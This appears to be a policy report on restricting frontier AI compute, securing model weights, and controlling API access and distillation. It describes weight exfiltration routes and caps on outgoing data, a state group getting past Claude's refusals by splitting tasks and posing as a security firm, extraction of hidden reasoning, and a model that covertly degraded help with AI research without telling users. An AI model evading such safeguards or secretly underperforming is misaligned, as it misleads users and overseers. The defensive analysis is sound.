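A company can also rent from several providers. Ten unlinked data centres with 757 H100s each would give it 7,570 chips, or about 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, without any of them exceeding the limit. Using all of these chips for one training run would be difficult because connections between distant sites are much slower than those inside a data centre. BIS might also argue that such a run linked the sites. But separate experiments, fine-tuning jobs and copies of a finished model don't need connections between sites. No single provider would see the total, so BIS would have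 to compare the records of all ten to find it.

### What a provider can see

A provider can learn a lot about a customer without opening the customer's files. It knows who pays, from which bank and country, how many chips the customer has reserved and for how long. It can usually also measure how much electricity the chips use and how much data passes between them.

The number of chips a customer rents, and for how many hours, puts a firm upper limit on the computation in a training run. A customer with 500 H100s for 60 days cannot have performed more than about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations at 16-bit precision. The pattern of use gives weaker evidence of whether the customer is training a model or running a service for the public. Training typically keeps a large block of chips busy for weeks, with heavy traffic between them and little to the outside. A public service exchanges data with many outside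 users and is often busier by day than by night.

Providers can use these patterns to tell a large training run from a chatbot service, but not a harmless model from a dangerous one. A customer can also disguise the patterns by sending dummy traffic or splitting up the work, though this slows the work somewhat. Large customers often rent whole servers and install their own software, so the provider can see little beyond billing records, electricity use and network traffic. This may be enough for the November rule, because the threshold depends on who can use the chips and how many there are, not on what they compute. Recommender systems are the exception, because whether they require a licence depends on the customer's purpose.

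### Provisioning audits

BIS also has to know whether providers are telling the truth. Avellar and Grunewald propose provisioning audits, in which an auditor checks how much computing capacity a cloud provider has supplied to its customers. Suppose a data centre has 5,000 working chips and its contracts assign 700 to restricted companies and 3,000 to others. The auditor would ask what the remaining 1,300 were doing. If the provider said they were idle, the auditor could check that claim against its electricity bills.

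Avellar and Grunewald rate these audits as medium in effectiveness and relatively invasive, because an outsider must be shown who rents what. Nobody yet uses them to enforce export controls. Their main weakness is that a customer can conceal its owner. An audit can establish that a company in Singapore rented 2,000 chips without revealing who sent it the work. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest independent audits of the customer checks that exporters carry out, which they also rate as medium in effectiveness but consider less intrusive. The two kinds of audit would complement each other if auditors applied both to cloud providers, because the first establishes how much computing power a customer rents and the second tests whether the customer is who it claims to be.

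### Earlier proposals for customer checks

The idea of making cloud providers check their customers predates the November rule. In 2023 the researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a scheme modelled on banking rules, which require banks to verify their clients' identities and report suspicious ones. When a customer rented enough computing power to develop a frontier model, the provider would check the customer, keep records and report high-risk cases to the US government. Egan and Heim wanted the government to adjust the threshold as technology changed, whereas the figure of 12 million TPP is fixed until BIS amends the rule.

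In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a different version, which would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of all their foreign customers and report any who trained a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. It would have covered chips inside the United States, which the November rule leaves out. The reporting duty rested on an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

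Egan and Heim argued that controlling rentals could be more precise than controlling sales, because a government can limit how much computing power each customer gets. A university in a restricted country could rent enough for its research without buying chips that it might pass on. The November rule keeps some of this advantage by allowing rentals below the threshold.

### Privacy, cost and the pull of other chips

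Customer checks expose business secrets even if nobody reads a customer's data. A start-up may not want the company that rents it computing power to know which companies it trains models for. Under the November rule, some of this information may pass to the chip seller, which may have its own commercial interest in it, and then to BIS. An independent auditor could confirm that the checks were sound without giving the seller the customer list, but BIS would have to accept the auditor's report in place of the details.

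Checking a large customer costs little compared with the rent. At $2 per chip-hour, 757 H100s bring in about $13 million a year, which would pay for a thorough ownership search many times over. Small customers are a bigger burden because an operator has to add their rentals together, so it must know about all of them. A provider that rents single servers by the hour to thousands of people may find it cheaper to refuse anyone with a connection to China. That would also exclude customers the rule was not meant to affect, such as a Chinese hospital that needs eight chips for a week.

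The largest cost would be lost business. Operators in Johor that cannot get licences will have to find other tenants, and Chinese customers will look for other chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that shielding Chinese chipmakers from American competition "only strengthens them abroad and weakens America's position". He was defending sales to China, but the argument applies to rentals too, since a developer that moves from rented Nvidia chips to Huawei's gives Huawei revenue and helps improve its software.

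Huawei's small output and BIS's warning about its chips limit this risk for now. The argument is stronger for running models, where Chinese chips are easier to substitute, than for large training runs.

### The dispute over BIS's authority

BIS gets its powers over exports mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The law firm WilmerHale questions whether the act lets BIS regulate a foreign company that provides computing power as a service. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its authority to remote access through cloud services. The bill attracted some support from both parties but had not become law by the time of the November rule. Unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

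Critics can reasonably ask why BIS wanted a new law if the old one was enough. BIS's answer lies in the wording of its rule, which regulates the chip and treats a change from permitted to forbidden use as a "transfer (in-country)", which the export regulations already cover. This approach is fairly conventional for new sales, because BIS has long required licences for goods that the seller knows are meant for a forbidden use. Its legal basis is much weaker for chips already installed in Johor, where the only change may be who logs in.

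A court could therefore uphold the control on new exports but reject the demand that existing data centres obtain licences. BIS would still have influence over operators that want more chips, because they have good reason not to offend the agency that licenses the chips. Relying on this influence is riskier than having clear legal authority, since it has little effect on an operator that already has all the chips it needs.

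US agencies may have disagreed about whether to issue the rule. The press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, and WilmerHale takes this unusual wording as a sign of such a disagreement. If they did disagree, BIS may face pressure from inside the government to grant licences generously or soften the final version.

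### How companies and governments may respond

Nvidia has said it will apply the remote-access rules worldwide and work with the industry to comply. Its cooperation matters because BIS has few officers abroad, while Nvidia can require screening records from data centres in many countries. Law firms have advised data-centre operators and cloud companies to raise objections during the comment period. Likely subjects include the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites.

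Foreign governments have less reason to help, since the rule restricts businesses that operate legally on their territory. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and threatens them with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips and a lower status in the US export-control system. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, speaking about Megaspeed rather than the rule, said that his country does not enforce American export controls but does not want companies to use it to evade them. If a data centre in a country with that policy ignored the threshold, BIS would have to decide whether the government was tolerating evasion.

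## Protecting model weights from theft

A company that cannot buy or rent enough chips to train a frontier model could steal the weights of an existing one. It would avoid the data collection, failed experiments and months of training, and would need only enough chips to run the model. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in a chip's memory, describes the weights as a compact form of the developer's whole investment, which a competitor could fine-tune or sell access to at almost no extra cost.

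A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte per weight, takes up 1 terabyte and just fits in the memory of a server with eight H200s (8 × 141 gigabytes, or 1,128 gigabytes). At $2 per chip-hour, the server costs about $140,000 a year, a thousandth of the price of a 10²⁶-FLOP training run. The server's total processing performance (TPP) is about 127,000, or 1% of what a data centre may rent to restricted companies without a licence. Chip controls would therefore do little to stop a small group from using the model.

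### How long it takes to copy the file

Developers often store weights at two bytes each, so a model with one trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes. A connection of 10 gigabits a second, or 1.25 gigabytes a second, could copy the file in about 27 minutes. A security team might not notice in time.

Limiting outgoing data lengthens the time needed to steal a model's weights. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used. If 1,000 researchers each needed 100,000 tokens of output a day from a model inside the data centre, they would need 400 megabytes a day in total, at about 4 bytes per token. A cap of 1 gigabyte a day would allow that, but copying a 2-terabyte weights file would take at least 2,000 days, or five and a half years.

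The cap is much less effective for a popular public service. If 100 million people each receive 10,000 tokens a day, the service sends out about 4 terabytes a day, twice the size of the model. A thief who could hide data in 1% of that traffic would have a full copy in 50 days. A thief can also compress the weights first, as *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) warns. If compression reduced the weights to a quarter of their size, copying them would take 500 days under the researchers' cap and less than two weeks through the public service.

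Defenders can use compression too, because text shrinks more than weights do. If the researchers' 400 megabytes compressed to 40, the developer could lower the cap to 100 megabytes a day, and even the quarter-size file would take almost 14 years to copy. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also suggests putting a weaker model between the strongest model and the user. The strongest model would send only very short answers, which the weaker one would turn into full text.

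### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, most of them at the research institute RAND, set out the security scale that many people now use. They identified 38 ways to attack weights, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. They then estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each attack, and proposed preliminary benchmarks for five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each of which adds to the measures of the one below.

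| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Main measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Ordinary precautions, such as prompt software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making untargeted or moderate efforts | Weights kept on servers, not laptops, and encrypted in storage |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Few central copies, few people with access, an insider-threat programme |
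| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Encrypted use on attested hardware, stronger isolation, stricter vetting |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | Isolated networks, hardware limits on outgoing data, close control of suppliers |

Nevo and colleagues describe the SL2 attacker as one skilled person with up to $10,000 to spend, and the SL5 attacker as about 1,000 experts with up to $1 billion. Even for SL5, they make only a limited claim. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) quotes their definition of an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations.

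### Where developers stand

Developers do not say publicly which security level they have reached, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, so outsiders have to estimate it. The speaker also says that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own laptops, which would fall short of SL2, though the practice seems to be declining.

Company frameworks describe the level of security developers are aiming for. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had applied its "ASL-3" security standard to Claude Opus 4. The measures included two-person authorisation for access to weights and early limits on outgoing data. The standard was meant to stop criminals and similar attackers, and Anthropic did not claim it would stop sophisticated insiders or states that singled out the company. It is therefore weaker than a full SL3, which covers insiders. Google DeepMind's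 2025 framework uses RAND's scale directly, recommending about SL2 for models that could help with biological weapons and up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. These recommendations apply to models that reach a given capability, so they don't show what protects Google's weights today.

The highest level now at least has a detailed specification, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which adds guidance to the US government's general catalogue of security controls. It would put weights in an enclave with a physical limit on how fast data can leave, set according to the size of the model. Hardware would enforce the limit, so it would hold even if an attacker got past every monitor. The standard assumes that the model is much larger than the outputs people need, and calls for other controls where it isn't, as with the public service that outputs 4 terabytes a day.

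*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* describes one such control, which checks whether a server's replies are ones the model would have produced. Data hidden in the replies would show up as deviations. The aim is to make covert copying take days or years instead of minutes or hours, which would help a developer move from SL3 to SL4. A specification and a research method are still far from a working SL5 data centre, and a developer cannot easily test its defences against an opponent with a state's resources.

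### What the defender can do, and what it costs

Developers publish little about how much security slows their research, so the costs below are illustrations with assumed numbers.

The cheapest way to protect weights is usually to keep fewer copies of them. Training tends to take place on purpose-built clusters that one team controls tightly, but running a model for customers spreads copies of the weights across rented chips, shared data centres and many countries, as *CloakLM* points out. Those copies may stay unchanged for months. A developer could delete old copies and serve its strongest model from a few well-guarded sites. Distant customers would then get slower replies, and researchers who used to make a copy for a quick experiment would have to queue for the guarded servers.

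A developer can also give **fewer people** access to the weights. Suppose each person with access has a 0.1% chance a year of leaking them, on purpose or by accident. With 1,000 people, the chance of at least one leak is 63% a year (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and with 50 it is about 5%. Most researchers can work through an interface that runs experiments without giving them the file. But if requesting access takes each of 1,000 researchers 15 minutes a day, the company loses the work of about 31 people. Researchers who study the inside of a model would probably lose more time, because they need to look at the weights themselves.

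**Encrypted use on attested hardware** protects weights from people who control the server, such as a cloud provider's staff. The developer stores the weights encrypted, and a chip must prove its identity and what software it is running before a separate key server releases the key. The chip then decrypts the weights only inside protected memory. Not all servers support this, and *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* cautions that the hardware features have limits. As with location checks, someone with laboratory equipment and physical access might extract the chip's keys. If encryption slowed a cluster of 10,000 chips by 5%, the developer would lose the equivalent of 500 chips, or nearly $9 million a year at $2 per chip-hour. Researchers also could not freely change the approved software, and they would find faults harder to diagnose because the protection hides the chip's memory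 from them too.

**Limits on outgoing data** cause little trouble when the outputs are text, but they hinder anyone who needs to send large files, such as training data or a saved model, to another site. The SL5 standard proposes placing the systems that need large volumes of data inside the enclave, or processing outputs there and sending out only the results. This saves bandwidth but puts more machines and people inside the protected area, where each is a possible weakness. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* also suggests limiting transfers between parts of the developer's system, so that an intruder cannot easily gather all the weights in a less guarded place.

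**Insider screening** covers background checks before hiring and monitoring afterwards. If a company hires 200 researchers a year and each waits two months for clearance before starting sensitive work, it loses about 33 person-years of that work annually. It may also lose good applicants, because AI laboratories recruit heavily abroad. Checks based on nationality would exclude many honest people and miss a citizen motivated by debt or a grievance. Monitoring what staff do with the model weights seems a better use of effort than trying to predict who is untrustworthy, but staff may resent it.

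Lastly, a developer has to **check its suppliers** of hardware and software. Its data centres run on other companies' chips, servers and network equipment, and its researchers install thousands of software packages written by strangers. A flaw or hidden function in any of them could let an attacker bypass the other defences. A developer can inspect sample equipment, buy from several sources and allow only reviewed software near the weights. These checks slow work down. Researchers could wait a week for approval to use a package that they could otherwise install in a minute, and holding back 10,000 new chips for a month of inspection would waste about $14 million of computing time.

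A developer could reasonably start by keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them, and limiting how much data can leave the systems that run its internal models. These measures slow research the least for the protection they give. Full isolation is much harder to justify commercially, because the developer has to pay for it while a competitor with weaker security moves faster. A government that wants SL5 protection would probably have to require it or help fund it.

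### Known leaks of weights

The best-known leaks of model weights involve people who already had permission to hold them. Early in 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum. In January 2024, the French developer Mistral said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed version of one of its older models. Outside attackers seem to have caused an earlier leak, in October 2022, when the image-generation company NovelAI confirmed a break-in and its models circulated online.

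Once stolen weights are public, the developer cannot recall them, and the effect is much the same as if it had published them voluntarily. A hidden mark in the weights might at least help the developer prove that a model found elsewhere is a stolen copy. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* studies this defence.

No state took the weights of a leading closed model in any of these cases. This is only weak evidence that no state has done so, because a skilled thief would try to leave no trace.

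### Thefts of designs and code

Prosecutors have had more success with stolen designs. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. He had taken more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents between May 2022 and April 2023 while secretly working with two Chinese companies. According to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026), the documents covered Google's own AI chips, its systems of graphics chips, its networking technology and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. The list does not include model weights. The FBI called Ding's conviction the first for AI-related economic espionage.

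Luck played a large part in Google's discovery of the theft. Ding had uploaded the documents to his personal Google Cloud account. CBS News' *Former Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for Chinese firms* reports, citing the indictment, that Google found the uploads only after learning that he had presented himself as a company's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. That was in late 2023, months after the last upload. A limit on outgoing data set to stop a 2-terabyte file would not have caught 2,000 pages, which might take up a few megabytes.

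Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* reports another case, which is still only an allegation. Prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room to capture confidential talk about the company's technology.

Both cases fit the argument in RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) that algorithmic insights, meaning methods and know-how, are much harder to contain than weights. A developer can lock the weights file in one place, but insights are spread across code, messages, experiments and people's memories. A spy can pick some of them up from a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The report lists 44 ways to attack these insights and proposes a separate five-level scale for securing them.

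Stolen weights give a thief a finished model, though not necessarily the knowledge to make the next one. Someone who steals better training methods still has to train a model, so chip controls still apply, but the thief needs fewer chips. Ding's documents could also have helped a Chinese company build its own chips and clusters.

In September 2026, US agencies accused Chinese AI companies of "industrial-scale" theft of American trade secrets, according to Egypt Independent's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* (2026). The accusation does not necessarily mean that anyone stole a model's weights, since a company can also copy some of a model's abilities from its answers.

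### The export control on closed weights

For a time, US export rules also covered weights that a developer deliberately sent abroad. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning, to the list of controlled goods as ECCN 4E091. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* explains that exporting them to any destination would require a licence, with a presumption of denial outside the group of close allies. BIS believed that no existing model had reached the threshold.

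The entry left out three kinds of model:

- models whose weights anyone had already published
- closed models built on published weights, if the extra training used no more than 10²⁵ operations or 10% of the training operations, whichever was higher
- closed models trained with fewer operations than the largest published model.

The last exclusion meant that the threshold could rise without any decision by BIS. If a Chinese company had published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, American closed models below that size would no longer have been controlled. This makes sense if the aim is to restrict only what rivals cannot already download, but it assumes that models trained with the same amount of computation are equally capable, which better methods can make untrue within a year.

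The control also applied to foreign developers. Weights trained abroad on chips covered by US rules would also fall under those rules, wherever the developer wanted to send them. A cloud provider helping a customer from outside the allied group train such a model was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export it.

BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) allowed companies headquartered in allied countries to receive model weights without a licence, even at sites in other countries, if the site met certain security requirements and was outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. The security requirements were probably the rule's most useful protection against theft, because licensing alone does not stop someone from stealing weights.

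BIS never enforced any part of the rule. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025 but gave companies until 15 May to comply, according to GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The announcement that BIS would not enforce it came two days before that deadline. BIS objected mainly to the rule's treatment of chips, but the control on model weights went unenforced too. The rule remained legally in effect for another 18 months, and Pillsbury, a law firm, says companies had to judge for themselves the risk of ignoring it.

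The rule of 19 November 2026 removed both ECCN 4E091 and the provision on weights trained abroad, as National Law Review and Holland & Knight confirm. Since then, developers have not needed a weights-specific licence to store a closed model in another country, although general export controls on help for weapons programmes and military intelligence still apply. BIS no longer has a rule that allows weights to be sent abroad only if the foreign site is secure.

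## Deciding who may use a model on its developer's servers

A developer that keeps its model closed can choose its customers, limit what the model does for them and end their access. Customers often use an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the model automatically.

### What the developer controls

| Control | What the developer can do | How a determined user gets round it |
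|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Give each customer a secret key, and cancel it | Steal a key or open another account |
| Countries | Refuse customers from certain places | Connect through a server in a permitted country |
| Identity | Ask for documents | Use a false identity or buy from a reseller |
| Functions | Refuse dangerous requests or send them to a weaker model | Reword the request or try another developer's model |
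| Volume | Cap the requests from each account | Spread them over many accounts |
| Monitoring | Search requests for signs of misuse | Use a service that keeps no record of them |

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says the company does not sell access to its Claude models in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, for national-security reasons. Customers who seem to be reselling Claude or connecting from an unsupported country may have to verify their identity, and Anthropic bans those who fail, according to its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Like cloud providers, model developers have to find out who is really using an account. This is harder for developers in one way, because even a cheap personal account can be useful to an attacker.

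A case from May 2026 involved most of these controls. Anthropic's biology filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic offers no service. Its operator sent traffic through the United States and used a service that kept no record of what customers wrote. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The operator then set up the platform to use more permissive models for biology requests that Claude would refuse, so the usefulness of Anthropic's filter depended on its competitors' filters.

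Filters also work poorly when the same knowledge can be used for both medicine and weapons. Two other researchers used Claude to redesign toxins, mostly for stated medical purposes, and the filter let nearly all of the work through. Anthropic concluded that it can safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to vetted users. Country bans are a crude substitute for vetting because they also block ordinary civilian science. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research projects, and most were civilian work of this kind.

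### Espionage through ordinary accounts

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002, which it believed worked for the Chinese state, had used Claude for espionage. The group directed Claude Code, a programming tool, against about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The group got past Claude's refusals by dividing the attack into tasks that looked harmless and pretending to work for a security company. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that did not work.

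The group did this without owning the chips or having the model's weights. It is less clear how much the model helped the group, because a state can also employ skilled hackers and the account is based on Anthropic's own records.

Anthropic says criminals, political activists and lone individuals, who have fewer resources, have since adopted the same way of working. One criminal stole a company's API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so he did not need his own account. Russian-speaking spies used Claude against more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and had it rebuild their malicious software whenever security products detected it.

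All of these attackers used models on general sale. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its stronger Mythos and Fable models, which have stricter safeguards. This is some evidence that the restrictions help, but few people had access to Mythos, and the most careful attackers may have escaped notice.

### Staged access step by step

Staged access means giving a model, or its most dangerous functions, to vetted users first or only to them. In outline, the developer does the following:

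1. **Test the model.** Staff and outside specialists measure what it can do, both with its safeguards and without them.
2. **Identify the dangerous function.** If only one ability is dangerous, such as finding flaws in software, the developer can restrict that ability and release the rest.
3. **Choose the first users.** For a cyber capability, these are organisations that can repair widely used software or protect essential services.
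4. **Widen access.** The developer admits more users as defenders fix the flaws and as safeguards improve.
5. **Withdraw access after misuse.** The developer cancels the account and looks for others that the same person controls.

The third and fourth steps require choosing how long the head start should last. Suppose the first users find 1,000 serious flaws and fix half of the remaining ones each month. After three months 125 would be left, and after six months about 16. The second three months would bring a much smaller benefit than the first, and by then a competitor may have released a similar model to everyone.

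Withdrawal works only for future requests. It can't recover answers that a customer has saved or software that the model has already written.

### The restricted releases of 2026

Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 through Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to help them strengthen their software against AI cyberattacks. The partners included Apple and Nvidia, according to Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*. Anthropic said wider access would depend on whether it could build good enough safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

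In June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to approved organisations and Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, to the public. Fable 5 passes risky requests to an older, weaker model, Opus 4.8. The company told Axios that it had set the filter cautiously, so some legitimate scientific and security work would also go to the weaker model.

Anthropic at first also made Fable 5 give worse help with some AI research without telling the user. *Behold Mythos!*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who called this "shockingly hostile". Anthropic soon changed the limit so that Fable 5 either refuses such requests or passes them to a weaker model, and tells the user in both cases. A hidden limit is harder for an attacker to probe, but it can spoil an honest researcher's results.

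Days after the release, the US government imposed export controls that in effect barred foreign users from both models. Anthropic then withdrew them worldwide, according to iTnews' *Anthropic pulls Mythos-class models globally*. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that some early testers, including Cisco and the industrial-security company Dragos, kept access to the April preview, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost it.

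About two weeks later the government let Anthropic supply some "trusted" American firms again. South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) gives safety as the reason for the original order. By 1 July the Commerce Department had lifted the controls. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reported that the department never explained the controls to the company.

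OpenAI restricted access to some functions of GPT-6 Astra when it released the model in September. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it classed Astra as its first model with "critical" cyber capability and limited the full cyber functions to a small group. Other customers can use Astra, but it refuses their advanced cyber requests. OpenAI planned to widen access through a programme called Daybreak.

| Release | Who got the full functions | What the public got | Defenders left out |
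|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Glasswing partners, such as Apple, Nvidia and Cisco | Nothing at first | Everyone Anthropic had not selected |
| Mythos 5, June | Approved organisations, and for a few days only American ones | Fable 5 | ENISA, until September |
| Mythos 5.1, September | Glasswing partners | Fable 5.1 | ENISA and the UK's AI Security Institute |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | A small group chosen by OpenAI | Astra without advanced cyber help | Everyone outside that group |

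### Who chooses which defenders come first

The argument for giving defenders access first is that they need more time than attackers. An attacker can exploit a flaw at once, while a defender has to write a fix, test it and persuade people to install it. Giving access to a few large software makers can also protect their many users worldwide. When Apple fixes its phone software, for example, people in Poland and Kenya can install the update. Developers can vet and monitor a small group more easily, too.

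But those fixes do not protect an electricity company that runs its own software and has no access to the model. Developers also have commercial reasons to favour large customers and suppliers. The people left out cannot vote on the decision or appeal against it.

In late May, Anthropic proposed giving the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to Mythos. The US order complicated the negotiations, which took months. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA would not receive.

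The UK's AI Security Institute was one of the first organisations outside the United States to test the original Mythos, but it did not get version 5.1 either. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a *Financial Times* report that British officials worried about a wider "protectionist" shift among American companies. Anthropic's reasons are not public. The institute did test Astra before its release, so its exclusion from testing Mythos 5.1 was one company's choice, not a general American policy.

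Letting governments decide who may use a model would make the decision more accountable only if they explained it. The Commerce Department explained its June order less fully than Anthropic explained Project Glasswing, and it restored access to American firms first. Outsiders could challenge decisions by governments or developers more easily if the criteria were published.

### How distillation works

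To distil a closed model (the "teacher"), a company sends it many tasks, saves its answers and fine-tunes a "student" model to produce similar ones. The company can also have the teacher grade the student's attempts, then train the student to give more answers like those that earned high grades.

The teacher's reasoning, the step-by-step working it produces before an answer, is the most useful material for distillation. The working for a mathematics problem shows the student how to break the problem down and check each part, whereas the answer alone teaches it little. Developers therefore hide the reasoning or show only a summary. Distillers try to make the model reveal it, for example by asking for a "translation" of its earlier reasoning. Anthropic describes a company that sent over 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique, and then used the few techniques that worked in a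 larger campaign.

Two studies mentioned in *AI-assisted annotations*, a set of reading notes, suggest when this works. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) found that student models learned their teacher's style but gained little ability on tasks that their training examples did not cover. Li and colleagues (2025) had more success with reasoning. They fine-tuned an open-weight model with 32 billion weights on 17,000 worked solutions, and it came close to or passed an early OpenAI reasoning model on mathematics and programming tests. Solutions containing errors worked almost as well, with a loss of about 3%, as long as the steps followed a sensible order.

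The two results are compatible if distillation mainly teaches a model to make better use of what it already knows. A company with a strong model would then gain much more than a criminal group with a weak one. The student model does not receive the teacher's weights, learns little about subjects the teacher's answers do not cover, and is unlikely to inherit the teacher's safeguards. Anthropic says its research found that students can gain dangerous abilities in biology or cybersecurity even when the copied answers contain little about those subjects, because better reasoning helps in every field.

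A few thousand good examples can be enough to copy a narrow skill, but copying a broad range of abilities takes many more. Suppose a distiller collects 150 million answers averaging 2,000 tokens each, or 300 billion tokens in total. At an assumed $20 per million tokens, the answers would cost $6 million, compared with about $140 million for a frontier training run. Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion weights on them would take about three weeks on 240 H100s.

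Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls because distilling at scale requires advanced chips. This example suggests that the fine-tuning needs fairly few of them. Chip controls probably matter more for the student model's initial training and for the trial-and-error training that often follows fine-tuning.

### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

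Anthropic published larger numbers in September. The daily averages below are simple divisions.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
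| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

DeepSeek's total was 80 times its February figure, either because it expanded its campaign or because Anthropic got better at detecting it. Not every exchange became training data. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, presented its answers as their own and saved at least some of them for training. Zhipu allegedly used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected.

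Other developers have made similar complaints. The House Select Committee on the CCP reports that OpenAI traced most of the distillation on its platform to China and some to Russia. Google described one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts and said such attacks also came from outside China. The committee also found a large market in resold access, in which one Chinese wholesaler supplied over 70 smaller resellers and handled more than $1 million of API use a day.

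The accused companies have said little in public. Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai abroad, did not immediately respond to Reuters in October, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, details of their requests and, in some cases, other developers' observations, but outsiders can't examine its records. Anthropic also competes with these companies and campaigns for export controls, so it stands to benefit if people believe its accusations. But OpenAI and Google have made similar reports, so the whole pattern is unlikely to be a mistake.

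No independent test seems to have measured how much the accused companies gained. A good test would train two copies of the same student model, one with Claude's answers and one without, but only the companies have the material to do that. The number of exchanges is evidence of how hard the companies tried, but it does not measure how much their models improved.

People also disagree about what counts as wrongdoing. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, and Lichtenberg (2026) describes a long-running debate over where fraud ends and standard practice begins. Using stolen payment cards is clearly fraud, but a customer who pays under its real name and trains a model on the answers may only be breaking a contract.

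### Detecting distillation

A single request from a distiller usually looks ordinary, and a single account can too. In one ten-day period, Moonshot allegedly sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six a day per account, which is too few for a limit on each account's volume to catch.

Developers look for links between accounts, such as a shared payment method, similar internet addresses or coordinated timing of requests. They also look for thousands of near-identical prompts about one narrow skill, and for attempts to extract the model's reasoning. Anthropic shares its findings with other developers, cloud companies and the authorities, because a distiller may spread its requests across several services. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests.

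Anthropic has also made it harder for distillers to extract Claude's reasoning. API customers receive the reasoning in encrypted blocks, which their software sends back with the next request. Distillers found that they could make Claude print the reasoning by editing the earlier part of the conversation. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the API now returns an error if that part has changed. On most of the affected models, the rule applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026, but on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 it applies to everyone. Honest developers who shorten long conversations or change a model's tools mid-conversation may have to rewrite their software.

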